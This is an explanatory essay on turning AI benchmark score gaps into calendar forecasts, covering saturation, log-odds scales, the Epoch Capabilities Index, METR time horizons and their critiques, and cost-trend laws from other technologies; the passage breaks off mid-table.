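# Can benchmark gaps be converted into calendar timelines for AI capabilities?

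## What it takes to turn a benchmark gap into a date

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or mathematical problems, and the score is usually the percentage that a system gets right. Developers run new systems on many of the same benchmarks as old ones, so the scores form a record of progress. Extending that record at its current rate gives an estimate of when the best systems will reach a given score, which is useful to forecasters, AI companies and governments. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in establishing that the test, the trend and the target meet the conditions needed for the estimate to be meaningful.

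### Scores, gaps and saturation

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), one of the best-known benchmarks, was released in 2020 and tests expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods from the research organization RAND, reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, that its successor GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and that human experts score around 90%.

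The frontier is the best score that any system has reached up to a given date, so it never falls. The threshold is the score that someone takes to mean that a capability has arrived. On MMLU, the experts' 90% is a natural choice. The benchmark gap is the distance from the frontier to the threshold, and the arrival date is the date the frontier first reaches the threshold.

A benchmark score depends on how a system is tested as well as on its ability. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) writes the observed score, in slightly simplified form, as Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε. Here θ is the system's underlying ability, p is the prompting or agent set-up, r is the computing resources available while the system works, j is the judge or scoring procedure, and ε is an error term. The function h changes with each version of the benchmark. A rise from 60% to 70% may therefore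 come from a better system, or from the same system with more computing resources. Costa uses the equation to keep track of what affects a score and does not fit it to data.

Benchmarks also stop distinguishing the best systems once they saturate. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) considers a benchmark saturated when the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top systems cluster well below that level, the benchmark has stagnated rather than saturated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. Matching human performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for saturation, because systems at the human level can still differ measurably from one another.

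Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the difference between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark with the noise expected from a finite test. The standard error of a score s is √(s(1 − s)/n′), where n′ is the square root of the number of questions (a deliberate understatement, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate). Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a ratio R, and the saturation index is exp(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1. If the best model scores 90% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, R is about 0.45, and the index is 0.82, which counts as high saturation.

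Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. This count is less reliable than the ranking of the benchmarks because it depends more on the choice of n′. Replacing n′ with the full number of questions barely changes the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.92), but leaves only 18% of the benchmarks in the same saturation band (of five). The index also uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so some of the 29 may have stagnated rather than saturated.

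A benchmark's lifespan matters as much as its difficulty for setting dates. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% already counted as saturated. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, cited GPQA on the group's podcast in 2026 as a benchmark that had lasted unusually long. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote so that a web search would not give away the answers. It dates from the end of 2023, and Burnham estimated that it lasted until the winter of 2025. A two-year forecast may therefore span the benchmark's entire remaining useful life.

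### The basic conversion

To get from a gap to a date, divide the gap by the speed at which it is closing:

time to arrival = (threshold − frontier) / rate of progress

Costa describes the same method in words: choose an indicator, estimate its rate of change, and solve for the date it crosses a threshold. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 60%, up from 45% a year ago, and the threshold is 90%. The gap is 30 points and the best score is rising 15 points a year, so at that rate it would reach the threshold in two years. Someone doing this calculation in December 2026 would predict December 2028.

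A forecaster could measure progress per doubling of training compute (the total computation used to make a model) instead of per year. They would estimate how many points each doubling has added to the score, then when developers will be able to afford enough doublings to close the gap. The public data are seldom sufficient for this. Costa assembled data on 62 selected systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a measured time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete with a stated probability. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems, whose developers don't release the model's weights, had no compute estimate. Release dates are far easier to find, so forecasters often measure progress against time, as a proxy for the research, chips and money that drive the scores.

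### Four assumptions behind the two years

The answer in the toy case depends on four assumptions: that the scale makes gaps comparable, that the rate stays the same, that the threshold is right, and that passing the test means having the capability.

Dividing the remaining 30 points by last year's 15 treats every point as equally hard to gain. The questions a system still gets wrong at 60% are presumably the harder ones, so going from 80% to 90% may take more work than going from 60% to 70%. A common alternative is to measure progress in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In log-odds, last year's gain from 45% to 60% is 0.61 and the remaining gap from 60% to 90% is 1.79, so the estimate becomes about three years instead of two. We can't tell from the data alone which scale is correct.

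The date also depends on the rate of improvement. Sarma and colleagues point out that trend extrapolation, which assumes that a quantity will keep changing at its past rate, cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. If the yearly gain in the toy case drops to 7.5 points starting today, the wait becomes four years; if it doubles to 30, the wait is one year. On MMLU, a real benchmark, GPT-4's score in 2023 was about 43 points above GPT-3's in 2020, a gain of roughly 14 points a year. At that rate, closing the remaining 3.6-point gap to the experts' level would have taken about three months. But in 2024 many of the leading models were still in the high 80s, with only a few points between them. Sarma and colleagues think it is unclear whether the models had converged in real ability or their developers had been optimizing toward the same target.

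Thresholds are less certain than they look, especially when they come from human scores. Akhtar and colleagues note that comprehensive human baselines are often impossible to obtain and that researchers measure the existing ones inconsistently. In the toy case, changing the target from 75% to 95% would move the answer from one year to two years and four months. A threshold can also be unreachable. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. If a tenth of a benchmark's tasks are broken in this way, no system can reach a 95% threshold without cheating, however capable it is.

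If a system can pass the test without having the capability, two years may still be a fair estimate for reaching the score, but it is not an estimate for the capability. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, shown MMLU questions with an answer option missing, guessed the missing option correctly 57% of the time, which suggests that its training data may have included the questions. Even without such leaks, a test covers a limited range of tasks. On the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham argued that, short of cheating, a high score is good evidence that a system can do tasks much like those in the benchmark, and that people go wrong when they infer a great deal more. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, agreed in principle but said it is hard to tell which tasks are similar enough to count.

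Costa adds a condition that applies to all of these. The uncertainty around a date should allow for changes in the benchmark itself, because over two years it may be revised, corrected or replaced, and the scores before and after may not be on the same scale.

### Who makes these conversions

Forecasters of advanced AI are the most visible users of these conversions. They usually try to predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above the human level. Forecasters use trend extrapolation alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models that start from computing power. The dates they get from extrapolation depend heavily on the assumed rate of progress. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading systems doubled about every seven months. Sarma and colleagues wrote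 in early 2026 that if this trend continues, AI agents could carry out week-long pieces of a project by the late 2020s. If the faster pace of the most recent data continues, they could do so in late 2026 or early 2027. Some forecasts, including AI 2027, focus on this level of ability because systems that reach it might begin to automate AI research.

AI developers have a more practical reason to care, because several have adopted safety policies that call for stricter precautions once a model reaches a given capability, and those precautions take time to prepare. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for instance by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level to warn that a model may reach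 that level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up and this margin becomes too small, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold.

This reverses the basic conversion by calculating a gap from the time until the next assessment and the rate of progress. With the toy numbers, a developer that assesses its models every six months while scores rise 15 points a year needs to set its alert at least 7.5 points below the critical level, or 15 points below it if the rate doubles. Google publishes no such formula and relies on test results, expert assessments and other information, but underestimating the rate would still make the warning come too late.

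Governments face this question when they write rules for AI systems that do not exist yet. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each signatory sorts serious risks into tiers and estimates when it expects to have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. The code sensibly allows a range of dates or a probability distribution instead of a single date. The estimate may draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies, and it must include its assumptions and uncertainties. The preamble also endorses extrapolating research and development trends when identifying risks. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models,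 but their dates matter most.

### What the date is a date of

A sentence such as "AI will be able to do this by 2029" can refer to a score on a named test, a capability in the laboratory, or an effect on the economy. The basic conversion gives a date only for the test score.

Sarma and colleagues divide what happens outside the test into three stages. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Next, the capability enters widely used products. Finally, it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

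The lag between a capability and its economic effects can last decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labor was 2116. Some of that 69-year difference may come from the wording of the questions, since Sarma and colleagues also list it among the survey's framing effects. In a cleaner historical example, productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electric power. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up for a program requires far less change than reorganizing a factory around it.

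Adamczewski described making this mistake with GPQA. If told in 2020 that AI would one day answer such questions, Adamczewski would have predicted much larger effects on the economy and society than had appeared by the time systems answered half the questions correctly. Burnham thought this was less damning because of the investment and revenue that AI has since attracted.

The laboratory date can also come before the public score, because a developer may keep a capable system to itself for legal or strategic reasons. This matters for policy because a dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely used, so Sarma and colleagues advise tying safety and security measures to the capability itself. They say labor and education policy can follow the economic effects, which gives policymakers more time to watch those effects develop.

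## Measuring the size of a gap

Dividing a benchmark gap by a yearly rate gives a sensible date only if progress along the scale has been steady. Percentages are a poor scale because they stop at 0% and 100%, so forecasters use two main alternatives. Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. Both scales show long, fairly steady trends, but it is less clear whether a step on either one always represents the same amount of progress.

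### Percentages and log-odds

Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 20% a year ago and is 40% now, and the threshold is 99%. The gap is 59 percentage points and the score is rising by 20 points a year, so a straight line reaches the threshold after another 59/20 = 2.95 years. Less than three weeks later, the line rises above 100%, the highest possible score.

Log-odds, which are log(p/(1 − p)) for a score p, have no such limit. With natural logarithms, a score of 20% becomes log(0.25) = −1.386, 40% becomes −0.405, and 99% becomes 4.595. The past year's gain is therefore 0.981 and the remaining gap is 5.00, so a straight line in log-odds reaches 99% in 5.1 years. That is more than two years later than a straight line in percentage points gives for the same data.

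| Years from now | Straight line in percentage points | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 64% |
| 2 | 80% | 83% |
| 3 | 100% | 93% |
| 4 | – | 97% |
| 5 | – | 98.9% |

The two lines nearly agree for most of the range, reaching 90% after 2.5 and 2.65 years, a difference of about two months. Almost all the disagreement comes from the last few points, and it grows as the threshold approaches the ceiling. The lines reach 99.9% after 3.0 and 7.5 years. The choice of scale hardly matters for a threshold in the middle of the range.

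Waiting for more data may not settle which line is right. The lines predict scores of 60% and 64% a year from now, but the standard error for scores in that range is about 3.4 points on a 200-question test, so a result of 62% would fit either. By the time the predictions are far enough apart to distinguish, the benchmark will be close to saturation.

Measuring a gap in log-odds also requires knowing the test's floor and ceiling. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores 25%, so a system that scores 40% has covered only a fifth of the distance from guessing to a perfect score. Broken questions put the ceiling below 100%.

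Limited evidence suggests that log-odds are the better default. Costa compared six systems that had taken both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a successor with different questions, more answer options and heavier demands on reasoning. In percentages, a 10-point difference between two systems on MMLU corresponded to about 13 points on MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, differences were almost the same size on both tests (a slope of 0.976, where 1 means equal), as they would be if MMLU-Pro were harder by a constant amount. But the 95% interval on that slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159, and six systems are too few to rule out a moderate distortion.

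### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A log-odds scale for one benchmark is still of little use once that benchmark saturates. The ECI gets around this by using systems that took several benchmarks to work out how the benchmarks compare with one another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one equation:

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

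Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit below the benchmark scores 27% and a model two units above it scores 88%. A benchmark has a steep slope when its tasks are about equally hard, so a small improvement in capability raises the score a lot.

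The log-odds of the score are α_b(C_m − D_b), so a straight line in log-odds on a single benchmark is the simplest case of the ECI. The full version also estimates how far apart the benchmarks are in difficulty and how steep each one is.

To make those estimates, Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with scores on fewer than four. The scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer sets every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1, then adjusts them all together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty on large values. If a model does well on an easy benchmark and badly on a hard one, its two scores help estimate the difference in difficulty between the benchmarks, which helps estimate the capabilities of models tested on only one of them.

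The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. The predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you multiply them all by a positive constant and divide the slopes by that constant. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI publishes the ECI on a different scale, where GPT-5 scores 150.

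The fit does not use release dates, so the method does not force capability to rise steadily with time. The frontier nevertheless rose steadily, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and this steadiness is the main reason the scale is attractive for estimating dates.

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.9 and a slope of 2, the equation gives GPT-5 a score of 38%. A score of 90% has log-odds of 2.2, so it requires a capability of 2.9 + 2.2/2 = 4.0. That is 1.35 units above GPT-5, or about two and a half years of progress at 0.55 units a year. With the same difficulty but a slope of 4, GPT-5's score falls to 27%, but the capability needed for 90% also falls, to 3.45, and the wait is about a year and a half. Models would therefore reach 90% sooner on the benchmark where GPT-5 scores lower, and a forecaster looking only at percentages would probably get this order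 wrong.

The slope and difficulty are hardest to estimate for new, very hard benchmarks, which are often the ones people want dates for. Nearly every system scores close to zero on them, so the results lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think the method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, which would tend to make its dates for them too late.

Describing each model with one number is also a simplification. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the equation explained on average 81% of the variation in scores. That is good enough to follow the general trend, but a forecast for one benchmark can be far off if the leading developers care about it more or less than average.

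### How METR measures a time horizon

An ECI score means little to anyone who does not already know the models. METR's scale uses a more familiar measure, the time a person needs for a task. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced this "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which used 170 tasks. The next version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks: 66 very short software actions, 157 longer tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and five machine-learning research problems.

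METR first times people on the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and asks them to work as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

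Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. How long the AI takes doesn't affect the score, so a system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

The next step is to fit a curve for each system that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. Alexander Barry, in a March 2026 analysis for METR, gives the formula:

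p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β describe the system. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks. The formula has the same form as the ECI equation, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. METR takes difficulty from the human timings, whereas the ECI infers it from the AI results.

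The 50% time horizon is h, because when t = h the expression inside σ is zero and σ(0) is one half. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is two hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If β is 0.6, so that success falls more gradually with task length, the 80% horizon is 12 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes. A forecaster who needs a reliable system should therefore start from a number much lower than the 50% horizon.

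GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the horizon mostly reflects which tasks a system can do, and only partly how often it fails at tasks it can do.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so it is natural to measure a gap in doublings. Going from 2 hours to 32 hours takes four doublings, and multiplying four by the doubling time gives the wait. Errors in the human timings therefore affect the date less than one might expect. If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves too, and the date for reaching a given horizon comes only one doubling time later.

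The timings are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through to the final results. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate seems more robust to timing errors than the horizons are.

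The rate could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test. The recorded times for those tasks would then be shorter than an average professional would need. This would compress the upper part of the scale and make progress look slower than it is.

### Order without equal steps

Gregory Lewis, then a contractor for the research organization Forethought, has made the most thorough case against reading these scales too literally. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) asks for an interval scale, on which one unit always stands for the same amount of what is being measured. Temperature has such a scale, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that AI capability does not, and that existing measures can show which of two systems is better but not by how much.

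The argument depends on how closely a score reflects the trait that the test measures, and how closely that trait reflects what people care about. Even if both connections are loose, scores can still rank people, but they can't show how far apart those people are. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better. Lewis thinks many claims about the speed of AI progress rely on this kind of inference.

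In the ECI, the logistic curve determines how large a gap between two scores is. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the gap from 27% to 50% is one unit and the gap from 50% to 88% is two. Another curve would give different distances, and Lewis points out that a straight line cut off at the top and bottom fits Epoch AI's data about equally well. The ECI also assumes that every benchmark has the same curve, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the results determine only the order of the systems.

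Lewis grants that using a different reasonable curve would barely change the overall picture. A more serious worry is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Designers build tests to separate the models available at the time, and benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes that are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. The ECI is supposed to correct for this, but the correction relies on the assumption about the shape of the curve. Lewis suspects that part of the 2024 acceleration on both scales comes from giving reasoning tests to models built for reasoning, but calls the evidence far from conclusive.

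Time horizons have a real zero and a familiar unit, but treating their length as an amount of capability leads to conclusions that are hard to believe. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so this one version update would count as a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. The same problem arises with any quantity that more than doubles between versions.

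Lewis suggests that the exponential trend may come partly from the human completion times used to measure it. These times seem to rise exponentially as tasks get harder for people, so a system that improves by equal steps in difficulty would show an exponentially growing horizon. The times also depend on who does the work. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the hired professionals on tasks taken from METR's code. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings of the horizon, so a forecast for "a week of work" could shift by a year or more depending on which group's times are used.

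Lewis also found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises almost linearly with the raw percentage of METR's tasks that a system completes. Each extra 6 percentage points correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon. The warning about percentages has an exception here because METR's tasks run from a few seconds to more than a day, a spread of difficulty wide enough to keep the relationship nearly linear over most of the score's range.

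I think this weakens a predicted arrival date less than it weakens a claim that progress has doubled in speed.

Changing the scale of the axis changes how large the steps look, but not the order or timing of events. A system crosses the 40-hour mark on the same day whether the axis shows hours, the logarithm of hours or the percentage of tasks solved. To predict when a system will cross a threshold, a forecaster needs only a scale on which past progress has been regular enough to extend.

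Both scales have met that condition so far. METR fitted several curves to the time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fit much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Neither METR nor Epoch AI uses release dates when estimating a system's ability, so the regularity is not built into the estimates.

However, this regularity is not guaranteed to continue. In the example of 20% and 40%, past progress is perfectly regular on two scales, but they give dates two years apart. A longer record rules out many more candidate scales, but never all of them. If the regularity comes partly from how people choose benchmarks, a change in those choices could end it. Lewis accepts extending a trend to a threshold. The objection is that the forecaster, in choosing the threshold, assumes the difficult claim, which is that a certain score or number of hours amounts to the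 capability in question.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people lowers the log-odds of an AI system's success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption by reanalysing METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a curve that can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others, but never fall. Their fuller model also estimates a separate difficulty for each task, allows related tasks to be similarly hard, and accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to end the same way. In 83% of cases, a system either passed a task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt. If attempts were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases.

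The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are, on average, barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the flexible curve was just fitting noise by dividing the task families into five groups and predicting each group's results from the other four. Both of their models beat the standard approach on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from six GPT-4-era systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

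The most capable current systems are now well past the flat stretch, so it barely distorts their measured position. But it does affect the historical data that forecasters use to estimate the rate of progress. A rise in horizons from 4 to 15 minutes looks like almost two doublings of progress, even though the systems' chances of success on tasks of any given length changed relatively little over that period.

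Surprisingly, the trend in METR's chart holds despite this. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into minutes, then rescaled the result to fit the chart. The rescaled values matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's method appears to track general ability on the tasks very well. The labels in minutes are less certain, which is a problem because people usually state their thresholds in hours, weeks or months.

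Forecasting when AI will handle much longer tasks requires extrapolating both ability over time and difficulty over task length. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the near-straight relation between difficulty and task length to continue beyond the current tasks. Even if ability keeps rising at the pace that has recently doubled the horizon every four months, the time needed to go from 40 to 160 hours depends on that relation. It would take eight months if the relation stays straight and sixteen if difficulty rises twice as steeply, but perhaps only a few weeks if tasks in that range are hardly harder than the 40-hour ones.

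The time a task takes humans may be a worse predictor of AI success outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the two correlated only weakly on video-understanding tasks. They also cite a study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant work.

### Changing versions and shared sources

Forecasters who follow a scale for several years usually have to combine results from different versions of it. Costa examined seven systems that METR had measured on both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1. If the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same constant, a doubling on the old scale would be a doubling on the new one, and plotting the two sets of horizons against each other on logarithmic axes would give a slope of 1. The fitted slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390.

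Two systems a factor of 16 apart on the old version would therefore be about a factor of 28 apart on the new one. Someone who measured the gap on the new version and took the rate from the old one would overestimate the wait by about a fifth. The size of the effect is uncertain because the interval for the slope, based on seven systems, is wide and nearly includes 1. Dropping one system at a time left the slope between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single system is responsible for the effect.

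Using training compute instead of calendar time doesn't avoid the problem. Only seven systems in Costa's record have both a compute estimate and a time horizon, and all are closed models from a narrow group of developers. A line fitted to those seven points cannot separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, better data or more effort at the time of use.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73.2%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. Costa calculates that the record is about as diverse as one with 1.85 sources of equal size. The figure describes only this audit, not the whole literature, and Costa does not criticize METR for it, whose openness about its methods made much of the analysis possible. But 52 results that share the same tasks and human timings can also share the same errors, so they provide much less confirmation than 52 independent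 measurements would.

The ECI is a partial check because it draws on many other benchmarks and uses no human timings. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicted the logarithm of METR's horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA alone. This supports the ranking of systems more than the shape of the trend, because any two measures that rise steadily from one generation of models to the next will correlate strongly. If Lewis is right about the effect of reasoning tests, the two scales may be distorted in the same way.

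### The 16-hour ceiling

METR's scale has also been limited by the length of its longest tasks. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks lasting 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty for the best systems of the time (METR, 2026). By May, METR had put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but only five tasks in the suite lasted at least 16 hours. METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

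The ends of that interval differ by a factor of about 6.5, or 2.7 doublings. That is almost eleven months of progress at one doubling every four months, and more than a year and a half at one every seven months. The upper end is also far beyond the longest task in the suite, which is less than about 30 hours, so it comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

To estimate a 50% horizon well, METR needs some tasks that the system usually completes and some that it usually fails. When a system succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its results on short tasks start to determine where the fitted curve crosses 50%. Extra successes on short tasks can then lower the estimated horizon. In an analysis for METR, Barry changed Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The perfect record on short tasks allowed a steeper curve,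 which crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

A handful of tasks could have a similar effect. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to a little over 7 hours, mostly because the model did unusually well on the five machine-learning research problems among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores look legitimate. Errors in the human timings probably inflate the horizon too, since the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include some whose times are too long. Barry's rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though this estimate is very uncertain.

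METR has since published results from a longer suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) presents new evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

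The 16-hour ceiling was therefore a limit of the test, and systems passed it within months. Timing becomes a problem again with longer tasks, because it is expensive to have several skilled people spend a week or more on each one, and estimates are less accurate than measured times. Longer tasks also create another break in the series, so forecasters need systems measured on both suites to join the new horizons to the old ones. Costa calculates that it would take about 31 such systems to reliably detect a 10% change in the size of a doubling.

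## How well cost and performance trends have predicted other technologies

The ECI and METR's time horizons have both risen steadily, but their records cover only a few years. Solar panels, chemicals and computer memory have much longer records, which researchers have used to test how well past trends, mostly in costs, predict later ones. They found that simple extrapolation works fairly well for technologies that keep improving. Its errors grow quickly with time, but forecasters can estimate their size in advance.

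### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a computer chip was growing exponentially. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that the doubling time lengthened from one year to two, with a period of 18 months in between, so even this famously steady trend slowed to half its original rate.

Researchers who study costs use the name for a more general claim, which is that the cost of a technology falls by about the same percentage every year:

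p_t = p_0 e^(μt)

Here p_t is the inflation-adjusted cost after t years, and μ is the drift, or average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year.

Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing by Theodore Wright. It relates cost to cumulative production, the total number of units that manufacturers have made so far. Each doubling of that total cuts the cost by the same percentage:

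log(cost) = constant + ω × log(cumulative production)

If ω is −0.33, each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.33), or about 0.80, a fall of about 20%. The usual explanation is that people learn by doing.

The two laws suggest different policies. If Moore's law is right, a buyer who wants a cheaper product only has to wait, whereas under Wright's law somebody has to keep making it. But the laws usually give the same forecast, because production tends to grow exponentially. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by r every year, Wright's law changes the logarithm of the cost by ωr every year, which is Moore's law with μ = ωr. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated r at 0.318 and ω at −0.380 for solar modules. Their product is −0.121, the same drift that the paper estimated from dates and prices alone.

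This works even when annual production is erratic, because one bad year makes little difference to cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this smoothing effect. When production grows by about 10% a year, the random swings in the growth of cumulative production are only a little over a fifth as large as those in the growth of annual production. Cumulative production then rises so smoothly over time that the two laws are hard to tell apart using historical data.

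Forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law diverge when production growth slows. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Moore's law predicts that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law predicts $12 to $15 under plausible scenarios with slower growth.

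### Six formulas and 62 technologies

A formula can fit past data well and still forecast badly. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting each formula to the data before a given year and then predicting the known costs in later years. The comparison covered 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of unbroken annual figures for cost and production. Errors were measured on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast of twice the true cost counts as equally wrong whether the product costs a dollar or a thousand.

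| Formula | What the cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright with a one-year lag | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close behind, slightly worse over long periods |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse over long periods |
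| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, inconsistent errors |

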